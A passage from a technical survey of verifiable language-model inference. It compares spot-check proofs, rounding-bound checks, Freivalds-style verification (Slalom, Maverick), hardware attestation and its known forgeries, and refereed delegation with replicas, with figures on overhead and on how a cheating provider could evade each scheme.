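A client that cares only about the answer would lean towards the fixed selection, but one that wants the full computation it paid for would choose layers at random most of the time, because a provider can save work in unchecked layers without visibly changing the text. Using the fixed selection for a quarter of the audits seems a sensible compromise, because it removes over a third of the harmful escapes and adds few others. These rates cover only the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, and a cleverer provider could escape more often. In a separate test, the scheme caught 90% of cases in which the provider used 4-bit weights.

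Anchuri and colleagues check a random path through the network. The client picks a random output neuron, and the provider opens its value together with the values and weights of all the neurons that feed into it. The client recomputes the output neuron, picks one of its inputs at random and repeats the check there, until the path reaches the prompt. Checking isolated neurons worked less well because the differences between two models typically showed up only in late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed. A path crosses every layer and ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot change.

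Checking a random path through the committed computation, instead of proving all of it, cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds, but each step of the path requires opening thousands of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, following a path once through the main matrix products of a layer means opening roughly 50,000 values and weights, or 100 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Over 32 layers this is about 3 MB, not counting the hashes that tie the numbers to the commitments. The openings also reveal weights, so the method currently suits only models with public weights.

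The security claim is narrower than that of a proof. Anchuri and colleagues define "other-model soundness", which means that the test detects a provider that ran a different model whose outputs differ substantially from the promised model's. In their experiments with such models, the test never missed a substitution. The definition may not cover a 4-bit copy of the promised model, because the copy's outputs may be too similar.

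A provider that forges a trace by hand is harder to catch. Two natural methods of forgery failed in the experiments, but Anchuri and colleagues concede that subtler changes to a language model's output make detection very unlikely, and leave this as an open problem. The large number of outputs is probably the reason. Llama-2 scores 32,000 possible tokens, so if a provider computes everything honestly and then changes two of the scores, a path that starts at a random output has a 1 in 16,000 chance of starting at a changed one.

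### Rounding bounds in place of an integer version

The proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* still cover an integer version of the model. On TinyLlama, this version and the floating-point original ranked the same next token first at only about 85% of 334,705 positions, so a provider that served the original could rarely prove a long answer. FlashProve-Next avoids this problem by checking the ordinary floating-point computation. Song requires every recorded number to lie within a calculated error bound rather than match exactly.

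A fixed tolerance would not work, because the possible error depends on the size of the terms, while the result can be much smaller than any of them. For example, bf16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so it rounds 301 to 300 or 302. Subtracting 300 then gives 0 or 2 instead of 1. If the computation adds 300 instead, the same rounding changes the sum, 601, by less than 0.2%.

Song's check takes this into account in four steps.

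1. The model commitment includes a table with the largest rounding error allowed for each kind of operation and number format. Storing a number in bf16, for example, may change it by at most one part in 256.
2. For a sampled block, which is a small piece of the computation such as one matrix product, the proof starts from the inputs that the serving software recorded and computes a reference output.
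3. The proof also computes a radius for each output number. For a matrix product, this requires the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. The provider therefore commits to a second matrix based on the absolute values of the weights, which doubles the storage for the encoded weights.
4. The block passes if every recorded output lies within its radius of the reference.

Each check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not accumulate from block to block. But the blocks have to be small. Song calculated a worst-case bound for a whole layer of Qwen3-0.6B, and it was about 10⁸⁸ times the change the layer makes, so any output would have passed. FlashProve-Next therefore records the inputs of every matrix product, which requires recording 6.7 to 7.8 times as many numbers as recording only what passes between layers.

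In tests, none of the 392,928 honestly computed blocks from two small models or the 1.85 million from five models on newer GPUs fell outside the bounds. Switching to 8-bit weights made every affected matrix product exceed the bounds, typically by a factor of 55 or more.

PyTorch's default setting, which lets the GPU add up parts of long sums in bf16, did break the bounds. In two of the matrix products of Qwen3-0.6B, it put 2,268 of 3,024 rows out of bounds, by up to 31 times. Turning the option off and computing token scores in 32 bits lowered serving throughput by 1.2–2.7%. Overlooking such a setting makes a provider's honest proofs fail but doesn't make dishonest ones easier.

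A more basic objection is that small errors, each within its bound, might add up to a different answer. *Seal, Then Sample* cites Zamir (2026), who constructed networks in which small deviations in each layer steer the final output. Song does not promise that two compliant runs give the same text. It is unclear how far a provider could steer an ordinary language model this way, but doing so would save it no computation.

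### Thresholds and measured proofs

Song's guarantee uses two public thresholds, σ and ρ, both 0.5 by default. In an accepted response, the share of bad computation in each pool is below σ and the share of tokens that break the committed rule for choosing tokens is below ρ, except with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. The number of samples required per pool grows roughly in inverse proportion to the thresholds, from 105 at the default to 205 when both are 0.3, 327 at 0.2 and 691 at 0.1.

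Song expects the work of proving to grow about as fast, to 1.95, 3.1 and 6.6 times the default. These multiples are ratios of sample counts, not measured times. Part of the work probably does not depend on the number of samples, so the real increase is probably smaller.

The measured proofs cover complete answers from two small models.

| Model and version of the prover | Samples | Total time | Proof size | Checking on a CPU |
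|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B, second version | 153 | 570 s | 8 MiB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B, second version | 6 | 273 s | 8 MiB | 7.2 s |

The first proof took about 1,000 times as long as generating the answer, and the second about 100 times. The improvement comes from a better proof method, a faster GPU and half as many samples, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. In a further test on Qwen3-0.6B with 12 samples, the verifier accepted the honest proof and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered hidden prompt.

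So far, sampling has not made these proofs faster than full ones. FlashProve needs under a minute for a request to a far larger model, while Song's prover takes almost ten minutes on Qwen3-0.6B. The GPUs differ and Song's code is a prototype, but part of the extra work is inherent in the design because the proof has to calculate rounding bounds and hide which layers and positions were sampled. For example, to hide the position of a sampled attention step, the provider has to prove the step as if it attended to the longest permitted text.

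Several parts of the system remain unproved or incomplete:

- The Qwen3-4B proof used only two samples per pool. A provider that spoiled half of one pool would escape a quarter of the time.
- For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, Song proved only a set of matrix pieces with public weights. This proof has no link to the answer that the client received.
- The design calls for tracing each sampled block's inputs back through three earlier stages, but the 315-sample proof traced them through only one.
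- Song has not finished the argument that the second version hides the weights completely.
- Computer-checked proofs in Lean cover much of the protocol. They do not connect it to the code that builds each proof, and they assume that the polynomial commitment is sound.
- There are no proven rounding bounds yet for linear attention, a newer kind of layer that carries a running state from token to token.

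### What can pass unnoticed

The guarantee does not cover deviations below the thresholds, which at the default setting can reach almost half of the counted work. The check is stricter than the guarantee, because the verifier rejects if even one sampled block is bad. With a seed from the client and 51 samples per pool, the verifier would have a 99.5% chance of catching a provider that spoiled 10% of a pool, and a 40% chance of catching one that spoiled 1%.

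If the provider derives the sample itself, it can keep changing a random value in its commitment until the sample contains no bad block. At a million attempts per second and 105 samples, this would take less than a tenth of a second if 10% of the blocks are bad, about four hours if 20% are bad, and almost 600 years if 30% are bad. The practical limit in this mode is therefore around a fifth of the work, not half.

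Some forms of cheating save much more work than the share of bad computation suggests. When Song skipped every other layer of Qwen3-0.6B and recorded zeros as inputs to the missing steps, the provider saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.011% of the computation counted as bad. The design therefore traces inputs back through earlier stages. Song reports the bad share after this correction as 38% in one place and 98.7% in another. Only 98.7% is above the default threshold, but 105 samples would almost certainly include a bad block in either case.

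A more extreme version of the attack defeats the correction. In an 80-layer model, a provider could replace everything it computes about the prompt with zeros from the sixth layer onward. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the work on the prompt, but only about 4% would count as bad. With a seed from the client, 51 samples would still catch the attack about 88% of the time, but a provider that could retry would need only about 70 attempts to get past the check. Song excludes the attack from the guarantee as too exotic. Nobody has measured how badly it would damage the answers.

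On long texts, a provider can also save work while staying within the rounding bounds. A token usually gives almost no attention weight to most earlier tokens, and skipping those changes the result by less than rounding does. With 32,768 tokens of context, Song found that this could save up to 55% of the computation, or 37% if the proof checks one additional number from each attention step. These are upper limits, because they assume the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore. Checking more blocks would not catch the skipped work, because every block passes. The answer should hardly change, but the client pays for work the provider did not do.

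With a closed model, the committed weights may themselves be fake. Both Song and *Seal, Then Sample* cite the Hollow-LLM attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large network whose secret weights are so simple that running it takes little computation. Such a network passes every check and would also pass a full proof.

For many clients, the most serious weakness of spot checks is that they can miss a small change to a single answer. Replacing one token can turn "safe" into "unsafe", and the provider can compute everything else honestly. In a 500-token answer, 51 samples include the altered token about 10% of the time, and 105 samples about 19%. A full proof covering every token would almost certainly catch the change. Spot checks are therefore much better suited to clients worried about a cheaper model being used for thousands of requests than to clients that have to rely on a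 particular answer.

Such a client can still ask for more evidence later, because the commitments cover the whole trace. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the verifier can request proofs of all the segments against the original commitments, which took about 21 minutes on TinyLlama. No one has yet tried this on the 70-billion-parameter model. Until the client decides, the provider must keep the trace or be able to reproduce it exactly.

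## Sending intermediate results for the client to check

A client can check every step of an inference without waiting for a proof if the provider sends the result of every matrix product along with the answer. The provider then does almost no work beyond the inference, whereas FlashProve's prover needs about 72 times the GPU time of a prefill. But the provider has to send megabytes per token instead of kilobytes.

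A client that has the intermediate results can recompute the nonlinear steps, which take a lot of computation to prove, and then only has to run a quick test on the matrix products.

### Freivalds' check

Rūsiņš Freivalds published such a test in 1977. To check the claim AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector s and compares Cs with A(Bs), so it only multiplies matrices by vectors. In the sum-check example, A has rows (1, 2, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 0), B has columns (1, 0, 2, 1) and (3, 1, 0, 2), and the claimed product C has rows (4, 11) and (4, 7). Suppose the verifier picks s = (2, 5).

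1. Bs = 2 × (1, 0, 2, 1) + 5 × (3, 1, 0, 2) = (17, 5, 4, 12).
2. A(Bs) = (17 + 10 + 0 + 36, 34 + 5 + 4 + 0) = (63, 43).
3. Cs = (8 + 55, 8 + 35) = (63, 43), so the claim passes.

If the provider had claimed 5 instead of 4 in the top left corner, the first entry of Cs would have been 65, and the verifier would have rejected the claim.

A correct C always passes the check. An incorrect C has at least one row with errors, say d₁ and d₂, and passes only if d₁s₁ + d₂s₂ = 0. If d₁ is not zero, exactly one value of s₁ satisfies this equation for any given s₂. The soundness error is therefore at most one over the size of the field from which the verifier draws s, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. Repeating the check k times with fresh vectors raises this error to the power k.

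For two matrices of size n × n, the check takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³. At n = 4,096 that is about 1,365 times fewer.

### Slalom: nonlinear steps in trusted hardware

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) applies this check inside a single machine. The verifier is an enclave, a protected part of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. With the small network MobileNet, the enclave classified 16 images per second, while an unprotected GPU classified 900. Slalom therefore runs all matrix products on the GPU next to the enclave. The enclave checks the results and computes only the nonlinear steps itself, which make up about 1.5% of the computation in the image network VGG16.

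For each layer, the enclave has an input x and an output y that is claimed to equal xW. It picks a secret vector s and computes Ws once. It then only has to check that y·s equals x·(Ws), which takes one multiplication for each number in x and y. It no longer needs the weights, so its memory use for VGG16 falls from 550 MB to 36 MB.

Tramèr and Boneh wanted 40 bits of security per layer, but the processor's arithmetic limited the size of the random numbers they could use. They worked modulo a 24-bit prime, so a single check with 40-bit random numbers would produce 64-bit products, and the processor's floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³. They instead ran two checks with 20-bit random numbers. For a 50-layer network, the GPU's owner then has a chance of at most about one in 22 billion of passing off a wrong result.

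The enclave can reuse its secret vector across checks. Tramèr and Boneh's bound on the chance of accepting a false result grows in proportion to the number of checks, so 40 bits of security fall to 16 after a million images on the 16-layer VGG16. This bound is overly cautious if the enclave draws a new secret after the first failure, because correct results always pass and so reveal nothing about the secret. The first false result therefore has only the original chance of passing.

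Slalom processed VGG16 up to 20 times as fast as the enclave alone. It processed MobileNet 3.6 times as fast, at about 58 images per second. The checks still made it much slower than the unprotected GPU, but requiring the provider to prove its work was much slower again. The largest network in the SafetyNets paper processed about 13 inputs per second with proofs on a laptop, and over 3,500 per second in Tramèr and Boneh's enclave.

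VGG16's layers produce 13.6 million numbers per image, or 54 MB at four bytes each. This much data is easy to move within a machine, but Tramèr and Boneh considered it too much to send between machines.

### Maverick: checking a product with a single vector

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless sends such data over the internet to a client with no trusted hardware. The protocol, developed at Yale, shares its name with one of the models tested, Llama 4 Maverick, so from here on "Maverick" means the protocol and "Llama 4" means the model.

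A language model generates one token at a time, so it multiplies each weight matrix W by a single vector x. Freivalds' check saves the client no work in this case, because testing y = Wx with a random vector r means comparing r·y with (rW)·x, and computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing Wx. Slalom avoids this by keeping r secret and computing rW in advance, but the verifier then has to read the entire model for every new r.

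Merbaum and colleagues start from a sparse challenge, a random vector e with only t nonzero entries, so computing eW requires combining only t rows of W. On its own, this check is weak because the client notices a single wrong entry of y only if that entry is among the t it picked. With 5,120 outputs and t = 31, the client catches such an error 0.6% of the time.

An error-correcting code fixes the problem by spreading each error over many positions. A toy code can turn two outputs (y₁, y₂) into the four numbers y₁, y₂, y₁ + y₂ and y₁ + 2y₂. Let W have the rows (1, 2, 0, 3) and (2, 1, 1, 0) and let x be (1, 0, 2, 1), so the correct output Wx is (4, 4).

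1. Before any request, someone applies the code to the rows of W. This gives a taller matrix Q with the rows (1, 2, 0, 3), (2, 1, 1, 0), (3, 3, 1, 3) and (5, 4, 2, 3).
2. The client encodes the output it received. The correct output becomes (4, 4, 8, 12).
3. It picks a random position, say the third, and multiplies that row of Q by x. The result is 3 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 8, which matches.

If the provider claims (5, 4), the encoded output is (5, 4, 9, 13), which is wrong in three of the four positions. Checking one random position therefore catches the error with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 without the code. In the full protocol, the client picks t positions, combines them with random coefficients and makes a single comparison.

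Preprocessing computes Q for every weight matrix. It involves no secrets, so the provider can publish Q and anyone with the weights can verify it. Each Q works for all clients and requests until the weights change.

### Choosing the sparsity and the number of repetitions

A false claim can pass one repetition in two ways. All t positions may happen to be free of errors, which has probability at most (1 − δ)ᵗ if the code makes at least a fraction δ of the positions wrong. Or the random coefficients may make the errors cancel, with probability at most 1/(|F| − 1), where |F| is the size of the field. With ℓ repetitions, the soundness error is at most

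((1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(|F| − 1))ˡ, where the exponent l stands for ℓ.

Merbaum and colleagues aim for κ = 40 bits, with δ = ½ and a field of 15 × 2²⁷ + 1 elements, so log₂(|F| − 1) is 30.9. Their Theorem 5.2 sets

ℓ = ⌈κ / (log₂(|F| − 1) − 1)⌉ and t = ⌈max(log₂(|F| − 1), κ + 1) / −log₂(1 − δ)⌉.

This gives ℓ = ⌈40/29.9⌉ = 2 and t = 41. Theorem 6.1 has the same formula, yet Merbaum and colleagues use t = 31 and cite that theorem. The "max" in the formula is probably a misprint for "min". For a field of this size, the proof requires only (1 − δ)ᵗ ≤ 1/(|F| − 1), which holds from t = 31, and "min" gives t = 31. The table shows the bound for several settings.

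| Sparsity t | Repetitions | Security |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 1 | 30 bits |
| 21 | 2 | 42 bits |
| 31 | 2 | 60 bits |
| 41 | 2 | 62 bits |

The tested setting uses two repetitions because one gives too little security, which puts it well above its security target. With two repetitions, 21 positions would be enough for 40 bits and would cut the number of rows to combine by a third. Raising t from 31 to 41 adds only two bits, because the field size then limits the security.

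Forty bits of security give more protection here than in a non-interactive proof. The client's challenge is secret, so the provider cannot test false answers in private, and the bound holds however much computing power the provider has.

### Checking many products at once

Qwen3-32B, the main test model, needs 257 matrix products per token. Merbaum and colleagues have two ways to combine checks.

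Products that use the same matrix are easy to check together. For each weight matrix, the client multiplies each token's input and output by a secret random number, then sums the inputs and outputs separately over all tokens. It then checks that the matrix times the input sum equals the output sum. Incorrect products go undetected with a probability of one over the field size, and keeping two pairs of sums lowers this to about 2⁻⁶².

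Products with different matrices can share one sparse challenge, but the client must still combine rows of a different Q for each matrix. The client can delegate this work too by sending the challenge to the server, which returns the combined rows. The client then checks these rows with a second code and a fresh challenge, which it draws only after the server has answered. The errors of the two stages add up. Delegation also adds a round trip, and for Qwen3-32B with two repetitions, the combined rows would total roughly 22 MB. The method therefore makes sense only if one batch covers many tokens.

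### Running the model on both sides

In the mode without input privacy, the client sends its prompt and the server runs the whole model, streaming the output of every matrix product to the client. The client recomputes the nonlinear steps from these outputs to get the input of the next product. It checks that each product is correct and that each output token had the highest score. Sampled answers also work if both sides agree on a seed in advance.

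The client's replay has to match the server's results exactly, even though a laptop and a data-centre GPU usually round differently. Merbaum and colleagues build all nonlinear steps from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, whose results the floating-point standard fully specifies, and they fix the order of the operations. The client can therefore check for exact equality without allowing for rounding differences.

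The matrix products use integers. The weights range from −127 to 127, and Maverick scales each input as finely as it can without any sum exceeding the field. Even if all 5,120 weights in a row were 127, the inputs could range from −1,548 to 1,548. The client converts each product back to floating point, so the numbers do not grow from layer to layer and a 31-bit field is large enough.

This rounding hardly affects quality. Merbaum and colleagues found that perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose by 0.04% for Qwen3-32B and 0.01% for Qwen2.5-72B, and fell by 0.2% for Llama 4. The server also answers with this integer version, so honest answers always pass the check.

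### Megabytes per token

The layer widths determine how much the server sends. In each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers, the queries, keys and values come to 10,240 numbers, the attention output to 5,120, the expanded list to 51,200 and the final output to 5,120. Together with 151,936 token scores, this makes 4.74 million numbers per token. Most are far smaller than the field allows, so the server stores each block of 32 numbers using only as many bits per number as the largest one needs, which averages about 2.9 bytes. The total should be 13.7 MB per token, close to the 13.8 MB that Merbaum and colleagues report.

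A client with a small GPU can reduce this traffic by storing some of the weight matrices and computing their products itself. On a desktop with a 16 GB GPU, storing 71 of the 256 matrices in the layers cut the traffic to 7.1 MB per token.

The next table shows the highest speeds that different links allow for Qwen3-32B. The last column gives the time to send the outputs for a 1,024-token prompt, at 13.3 MB per token because prompt tokens do not need scores.

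| Link | Laptop, tokens per second | Desktop, tokens per second | Sending the outputs for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mb/s | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 9 | 18 | 109 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 91 | 176 | 11 seconds |

Merbaum and colleagues measured 8 tokens per second on the laptop and 18 on the desktop over a 1 Gb/s link, so the link was indeed the limit. The client's own computation took longer than the transfer only on the laptop after prompts of 2,048 tokens or more, and a faster link would help little in that case. At 10 Gb/s, the client would probably be the limit in most cases.

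### Measured speeds

These speeds were 81 to 270 times those of local inference with llama.cpp, which took almost an hour for 128 tokens on the laptop and about ten minutes on the desktop. The 8-bit model did not fit in either machine's memory, so llama.cpp had to read part of it from disk for every token. A 4-bit copy would take about 16 GB and fit in the laptop's memory, so a user who accepted that version would see a much smaller speed-up.

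With Llama 4, the laptop reached 7 to 15 tokens per second and the desktop 24 to 33, although neither could run the model on its own. Llama 4 is twelve times the size of Qwen3-32B but produces less traffic, because each token uses only a small part of the model. At 15 tokens per second, a 1 Gb/s link can carry at most 8.3 MB per token.

Long prompts are a bigger problem than you would expect from these speeds. On the laptop, the first token of Qwen3-32B's answer arrived in about half the time it took with llama.cpp, but the transfer alone takes almost two minutes for a 1,024-token prompt. The desktop avoided the transfer by processing the prompt itself from a 31 GB copy of the weights, and was 7 to 11 times faster than llama.cpp. Neither client could do this for Llama 4.

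This also qualifies the comparison with FlashProve, in which Merbaum and colleagues set their generation speeds against the 58.8 seconds FlashProve needs to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt. Most of FlashProve's work goes into the prompt, and with Llama 4, Maverick may need about a minute just to send the client the outputs for a prompt of that length. Maverick's clear advantage comes after the prompt, when the client gets several verified tokens per second. The provider also doesn't need proving hardware.

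### After every token or once at the end

With Maverick, the client can check each token as it arrives or wait until the answer is complete and check the sums over all tokens. Waiting saves very little, because one check takes 8.5 milliseconds on the laptop and 4.8 on the desktop, while the data for one token of Qwen3-32B takes 120 milliseconds to reach the laptop. As long as the link is the bottleneck, the client can check tokens during the transfer without losing speed.

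Checking at the end helped only when the client's computation was the bottleneck, with gains of 6–7% on the laptop with Qwen3-32B and up to 8% on the desktop with Llama 4. But the user then reads unverified text until the last token arrives. Checking each token as it arrives is better for most clients.

### Fresh challenges and storage

In the main speed tests, the client combined the rows of Q in advance, kept the results secret and reused them for all requests, much as Slalom's enclave does, so it did not need the sparse challenge or the code. Storage was therefore small, at 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B and 3.3 GB for Llama 4, mostly for the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

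The code makes it faster for the client to prepare a new challenge. With Maverick, the desktop read 747 MB of Q and finished in about 1.5 seconds, while with Slalom's method it had to read all 32 GB of weights, which took over 7 seconds. When the client changed its challenge after every request, Maverick handled short requests 1.5 to 3 times as fast as Slalom's method. The two were equally fast for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer, because the client could prepare the next challenge in the background.

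This advantage requires keeping Q on disk. In the test, Q took 8 bytes per weight, which is 256 GB for Qwen3-32B and would be 3.2 TB for Llama 4. A client that draws a new challenge only after a failed check loses almost no security, so most clients don't need Q after setup.

### Where the approach stops working

The weights have to be public. The client needs them, or something computed from them, to check the products, and the outputs would reveal closed weights anyway. A client could work out a matrix with 5,120 columns from 5,120 linearly independent inputs and their outputs, which it would collect in a few long conversations. Slalom does not have this problem, because its enclave checks the products on the provider's side.

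The client also has to do the attention step, which takes more computation as the text grows. In Qwen3-32B, attention for a new token takes about a million multiplications per earlier token. At around 30,000 tokens of context, the client would do as many multiplications for attention as the server does for the weights. It would also have to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, about 8 GB at two bytes per number.

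Providers may object to the traffic even if their GPUs do no extra work. For every million tokens that Qwen3-32B generates, the provider would have to send 13.8 terabytes of outputs. Even at one cent per gigabyte, this would cost $138, while Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating a million tokens at a few dollars. A server that generates 1,000 tokens per second across all its clients would have to send 110 gigabits per second.

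Maverick can also hide the client's prompt by masking the inputs, but the client and server then have to exchange data for each of the 257 products. At the test network's round-trip time of 10 milliseconds, these exchanges would take at least 2.6 seconds per token. Merbaum and colleagues therefore suggest this mode only for machines in the same data centre.

### Small devices on a home network

VeriSplit, Zhang and colleagues' scheme for small home devices, sends less data by checking only some of the intermediate results. The worker (the borrowed machine) returns the answer with a commitment to all intermediate values. When the device has time, it requests some of these values and recomputes them. VeriSplit keeps the model in floating point, so it does not use Freivalds' check, and checking a value takes as much arithmetic as computing it.

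In a test with VGG16, a Raspberry Pi needed 1,746 milliseconds to classify an image on its own and 491 milliseconds with the worker's help. Checking 1% of the intermediate values took another 1,503 milliseconds, including the transfer over Wi-Fi. If the device checks every answer, it spends more time in total than it would without help. It saves time overall if it checks fewer than about five answers in six, and it gets the answer sooner whether or not it checks.

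A 1% check is also weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' formula implies. They assume that the device picks individual values at random, but the device picks contiguous blocks, each about 1% of a layer's output. If a worker confines its errors to a tenth of one layer's blocks, a check of one block per layer misses them nine times in ten.

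## Relying on secure hardware, replicas or penalties

A client does not need a proof if it has another good reason to believe the answer. Secure hardware can sign a statement identifying the software it runs, a second provider can run the same job, or the provider can put up a deposit that it loses if it cheats.

Supporters of these methods argue mainly that proofs take too much computation. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimated that making a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the model. *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024) predicted that a proof for a 70-billion-parameter model would take days or weeks. FlashProve does better than both estimates, but it still needs about 72 times the GPU time of a prefill, while secure hardware can now add as little as 1–3% overhead. Secure hardware also works with the provider's ordinary floating-point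 model, random sampling and long prompts.

### Remote attestation

Slalom's enclave is a small trusted execution environment (TEE). Current TEEs shield a whole virtual machine and its GPUs from the machine's owner. A distant client learns what runs inside through remote attestation:

1. When the protected machine starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads.
2. The processor signs this hash with a key inside the chip. A chain of certificates links the key to the manufacturer. The GPU produces a signed report of its own.
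3. The client checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. The client then sends its prompt over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

The signed hash identifies the serving software. For the client to know which model is running, that software must check the weights, which can stay secret, against a published hash before loading them, and someone must have inspected the software.

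*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low overhead figures. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) and *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested the previous GPU generation.

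| Source | Set-up | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 229-billion-parameter model, four B200 GPUs, tuned software | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Same model, eight B200 GPUs, tuned software | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 34–39% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100 | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100 | 17.5% |
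| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |

Wang and colleagues report 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide by the throughput of the protected run, while the table divides by the throughput of the unprotected run. Requests in their tests also took 21% and 27% longer.

Much of the spread comes from the software. Protection hardly slows the arithmetic, but it encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPU and between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that each command to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the serving program vLLM sent about 185 commands per step, which lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Bundling the commands and copying results in the background removes most of this delay. Traffic between GPUs must still be encrypted, which mainly slows the processing of prompts. With a 1,024-token prompt on eight GPUs, the loss was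 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. These figures exclude the time for attestation.

### Small devices

A sensor or camera that runs a small model can also attest to its results. In this case the device is the provider, and the client wants to know that malware on the device has not forged the result. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) is such a system, built for a cheap microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M33 processor.

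VECoDI produces a "proof of execution", a signed statement that a particular program ran to completion and gave a particular output, whereas ordinary attestation would show only which software the device holds. The 76 KB test model is too big for the chip's secure area, which has 64 KB of memory, so VECoDI runs the model in ordinary memory and temporarily locks out all other software. A small program in the secure area sets up the lock, starts the inference with interrupts off, and signs the result together with a counter that prevents replays. The inference program reads the sensor directly, so the verifier doesn't need the image.

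The isolation added 0.83 milliseconds (0.07%) to an inference of 1,161 milliseconds, and signing the output added another 230 milliseconds (about 20%). Kiri and colleagues leave the signing time out of their headline figure because a device that ran everything in the secure area would also have to sign its output. For a client whose alternative is an unsigned answer, the overhead is about 20%.

VECoDI also cuts the code in the secure area from 34,865 lines to 1,523, which leaves fewer places for a serious bug. Bugs in the inference program can still produce false results with valid signatures. Kiri and colleagues exclude physical attacks, although the owner of a sensor usually has physical access to it.

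### A fixed level of trust

Unlike a proof system, attestation has no setting that a client can raise for more security. The client relies on the manufacturer's keys, firmware and chip design, and more reports from the same hardware do not make these safer. A 5% chance that the provider can forge reports is still 5% after 10,000 valid reports. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, note that extracting the attestation key from a single GPU voids all guarantees.

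Researchers have repeatedly shown that attestation can be forged. In *Poster: TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment worth less than $1,000 to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running the workload without protection. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues forged attestation reports for Intel's current technology. Both attacks require physical access to the machine, but XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a way to forge reports on AMD's equivalent with software alone.

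Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security announcement, repeats that the company does not undertake to prevent such physical attacks. That position makes sense for a customer who trusts the data centre's operator and fears other tenants or intruders. In verifiable inference, the operator is often the party the client distrusts. Attestation is therefore more convincing when the provider rents its machines from a large cloud company that has no stake in any fraud.

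Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun to verify that a machine is in a secure data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes robust hardware fixes as unrealistic for now and proposes that an organization endorse particular machines. Either remedy requires the client to trust another party.

The connection between client and server is a separate weak point. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a client can verify a genuine server and still end up connected to a compromised one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this.

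### Refereed delegation

Refereed delegation does without trusted chips. The client gives the same job to two or more providers, called replicas, and needs only one of them to be honest. If two runs start from the same data and end with different answers, there must be a first operation at which they part, and a referee has to check only that one. The referee can be the client. Arun and colleagues' system, Verde, works as follows for inference:

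1. Both replicas run the model and send their answers with a commitment to the computation. If the answers match, the client accepts.
2. If they differ, each replica sends hashes that describe every operation with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation whose hashes differ.
3. If the replicas disagree about which operation belongs there, the referee looks it up in the model's description. If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the committed weights or the output of the earlier operation.
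4. If they agree on everything except the output, the referee computes that operation and rejects the replica that got it wrong.

Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the resources it takes to run the model. The referee can also split a large operation further. A single disputed entry in one of Qwen2.5-32B's matrix products may depend on 5,120 weights and 5,120 inputs, or 41 kilobytes in 32-bit numbers.

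Adding replicas increases security, but each one must run the full inference. Suppose a tenth of providers are dishonest and the client picks replicas independently. Two replicas are then both dishonest 1% of the time, and each additional replica adds 3.3 bits of security. Reaching about 40 bits would take 12 replicas. Arun and colleagues warn that replicas may collude or share a data centre, in which case adding more helps less.

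Honest replicas must also agree to the last bit, which Verde ensures with RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions across GPU types. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer inference took than with standard software, in 32-bit arithmetic on a single GPU:

| Model | A100 GPU | T4 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 84% | 74% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 58% | 218% |
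| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 98% | Not reported |

The 58–98% slowdown thus applies only to the A100. With two replicas, the total is 3.2 to 4 times the computation of one ordinary run on that GPU, and 6.4 times for the smaller Llama on a T4. These multiples understate the overhead relative to commercial servers, which mostly use faster formats of 16 bits or fewer. RepOps also does not yet support models spread over several GPUs. An 80 GB GPU holds at most 20 billion parameters at 32 bits each, so RepOps cannot yet run the largest models.

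Srivastava and colleagues, who use a similar procedure to verify training, replace some of this computation with communication. Their trainer computes in higher precision, rounds the results, and records the rounding direction whenever another GPU might round differently. An auditor on different hardware rounds in the recorded directions and gets identical numbers. Arun and colleagues put the slowdown at 20–40% for training GPT-2, with 18 MB of rounding records per training step. They object that the method assumes hardware differences never affect the digits kept after rounding. Nobody seems to have measured the method's performance when serving language models.

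### Deposits and penalties

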